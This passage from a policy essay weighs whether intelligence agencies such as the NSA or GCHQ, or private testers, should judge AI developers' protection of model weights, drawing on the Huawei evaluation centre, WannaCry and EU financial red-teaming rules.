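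So the NSA would be most useful for testing developers that have already withstood every attack a commercial team can try. Using it to find forgotten clusters would waste its rare skills.

### Objections to intelligence agencies as judges

An agency that works in secret is hard to hold to account for a bad verdict. After Chinese hackers broke into Google's systems, the company turned to the NSA for help, according to news reports in 2010. A privacy group asked for the records, and in 2012 a federal appeals court let the NSA refuse to confirm or deny any relationship with Google. If the NSA reviewed a developer today, the public might not learn about the review. A developer that failed might not be told why, and it would have trouble appealing against evidence it couldn't see.

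Secrecy also hides weak testing. VandeHei approves of the NSA's role but compares its treatment of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and writes that the reason for the secrecy isn't entirely clear.

A second problem is that intelligence agencies sometimes want software flaws to stay unfixed. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Windows for its own use for about five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Within weeks, in May 2017, the WannaCry attack used the tool to disrupt organisations around the world, including British hospitals. The US government later attributed the attack to North Korea. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many users hadn't installed it.

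The US and British governments both have processes for deciding whether to disclose software flaws they discover, and both let agencies keep some secret. Suppose NSA testers could reach a developer's weights through an undisclosed flaw in software that foreign governments also use. Telling the developer would protect the model but might close off a source of intelligence. The agency could instead report a failure without explaining it, so the developer couldn't fix the problem, or it could omit the flaw and report a pass.

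This conflict is real but limited. A government that believed a rival was about to steal its country's best AI model would have a strong reason to disclose the flaw. The temptation to stay silent is greater when the model belongs to a foreign company.

Foreign distrust is probably the hardest objection to overcome. A French or Chinese developer would be very unlikely to invite the NSA to map its network. European officials also remember that, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, GCHQ hacked the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom, whose customers included EU institutions. The AI Office might accept advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on known threats, but relying on a secret GCHQ verdict about a company competing in the European market would be awkward.

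### Dividing the work

No single organization has all the necessary competence, so several would realistically have to work together. In the simplest arrangement, an intelligence agency attacks the developer's systems with the developer's consent and tells the regulator only whether the attack succeeded. The regulator learns no details that a spy could use and doesn't need clearances for its whole staff.

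However, the regulator has to trust that the agency tried hard, looked at every system that holds model weights, used its best techniques and reported what it found. If the agency reports only a "pass", the regulator can't tell whether the work took two days or six months.

The agency could make the verdict more useful without revealing the defences. It could state how many people did the testing and for how long, what access they started with, which class of attacker they imitated, and whether they left any system untested. It could also state whether it had told the developer about every flaw it used or found. An agency that wanted to keep a flaw secret might refuse to sign that last statement, and the regulator would then know not to rely on the pass.

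The regulator can also test the agency. With the developer's help, the regulator could hide ten weaknesses, such as a dummy copy of the weights on an unlisted server, and see how many the agency reports. If the agency finds only four, the regulator should doubt its thoroughness. Finding all ten would be less conclusive, because a civilian regulator can plant only the kinds of flaw it knows about.

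Britain tried a more open arrangement with Huawei, a Chinese company that supplied equipment to British phone networks. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearances examined its products. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre published yearly reports, and an accounting firm checked whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

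The board criticised Huawei even though the company paid for the work. In 2019 it said it could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, mainly because Huawei's software engineering was poor. It also reported that the centre couldn't be sure the source code it examined matched the software running in the networks.

The Huawei centre is good evidence that intelligence experts can publish a frank verdict without disclosing the flaws they found. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a domestic company, since British officials already distrusted Huawei and had no national champion to protect.

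Financial regulators rely more on private testers. Under an EU law that has applied since January 2025, important financial firms must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Specialists first work out which attackers threaten the firm and how they operate, and a test team then imitates them for at least twelve weeks. The firm gives its regulator a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The AI Office could copy much of this without waiting for an intelligence agency, though twelve weeks is well short of the year that RAND assumes for a standard state operation.

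Under California's recommendations, the state would set the standard and independent bodies would check whether developers meet it. The state wouldn't need many hackers, but it would need enough people who could tell when an assessor had only gone through a checklist. It would probably have to recruit them from the businesses it oversees.

None of these arrangements provides a judge whom every government would accept. European regulators could ask a national agency in France or Germany to test developers that operate in Europe, but they would have to trust a French agency's verdict on Mistral, just as they would an American agency's verdict on OpenAI. Having agencies from two countries test the same developer would make it harder for either to hide favouritism towards a company from its own country, but it would also reveal the location of the model weights to a second intelligence service.
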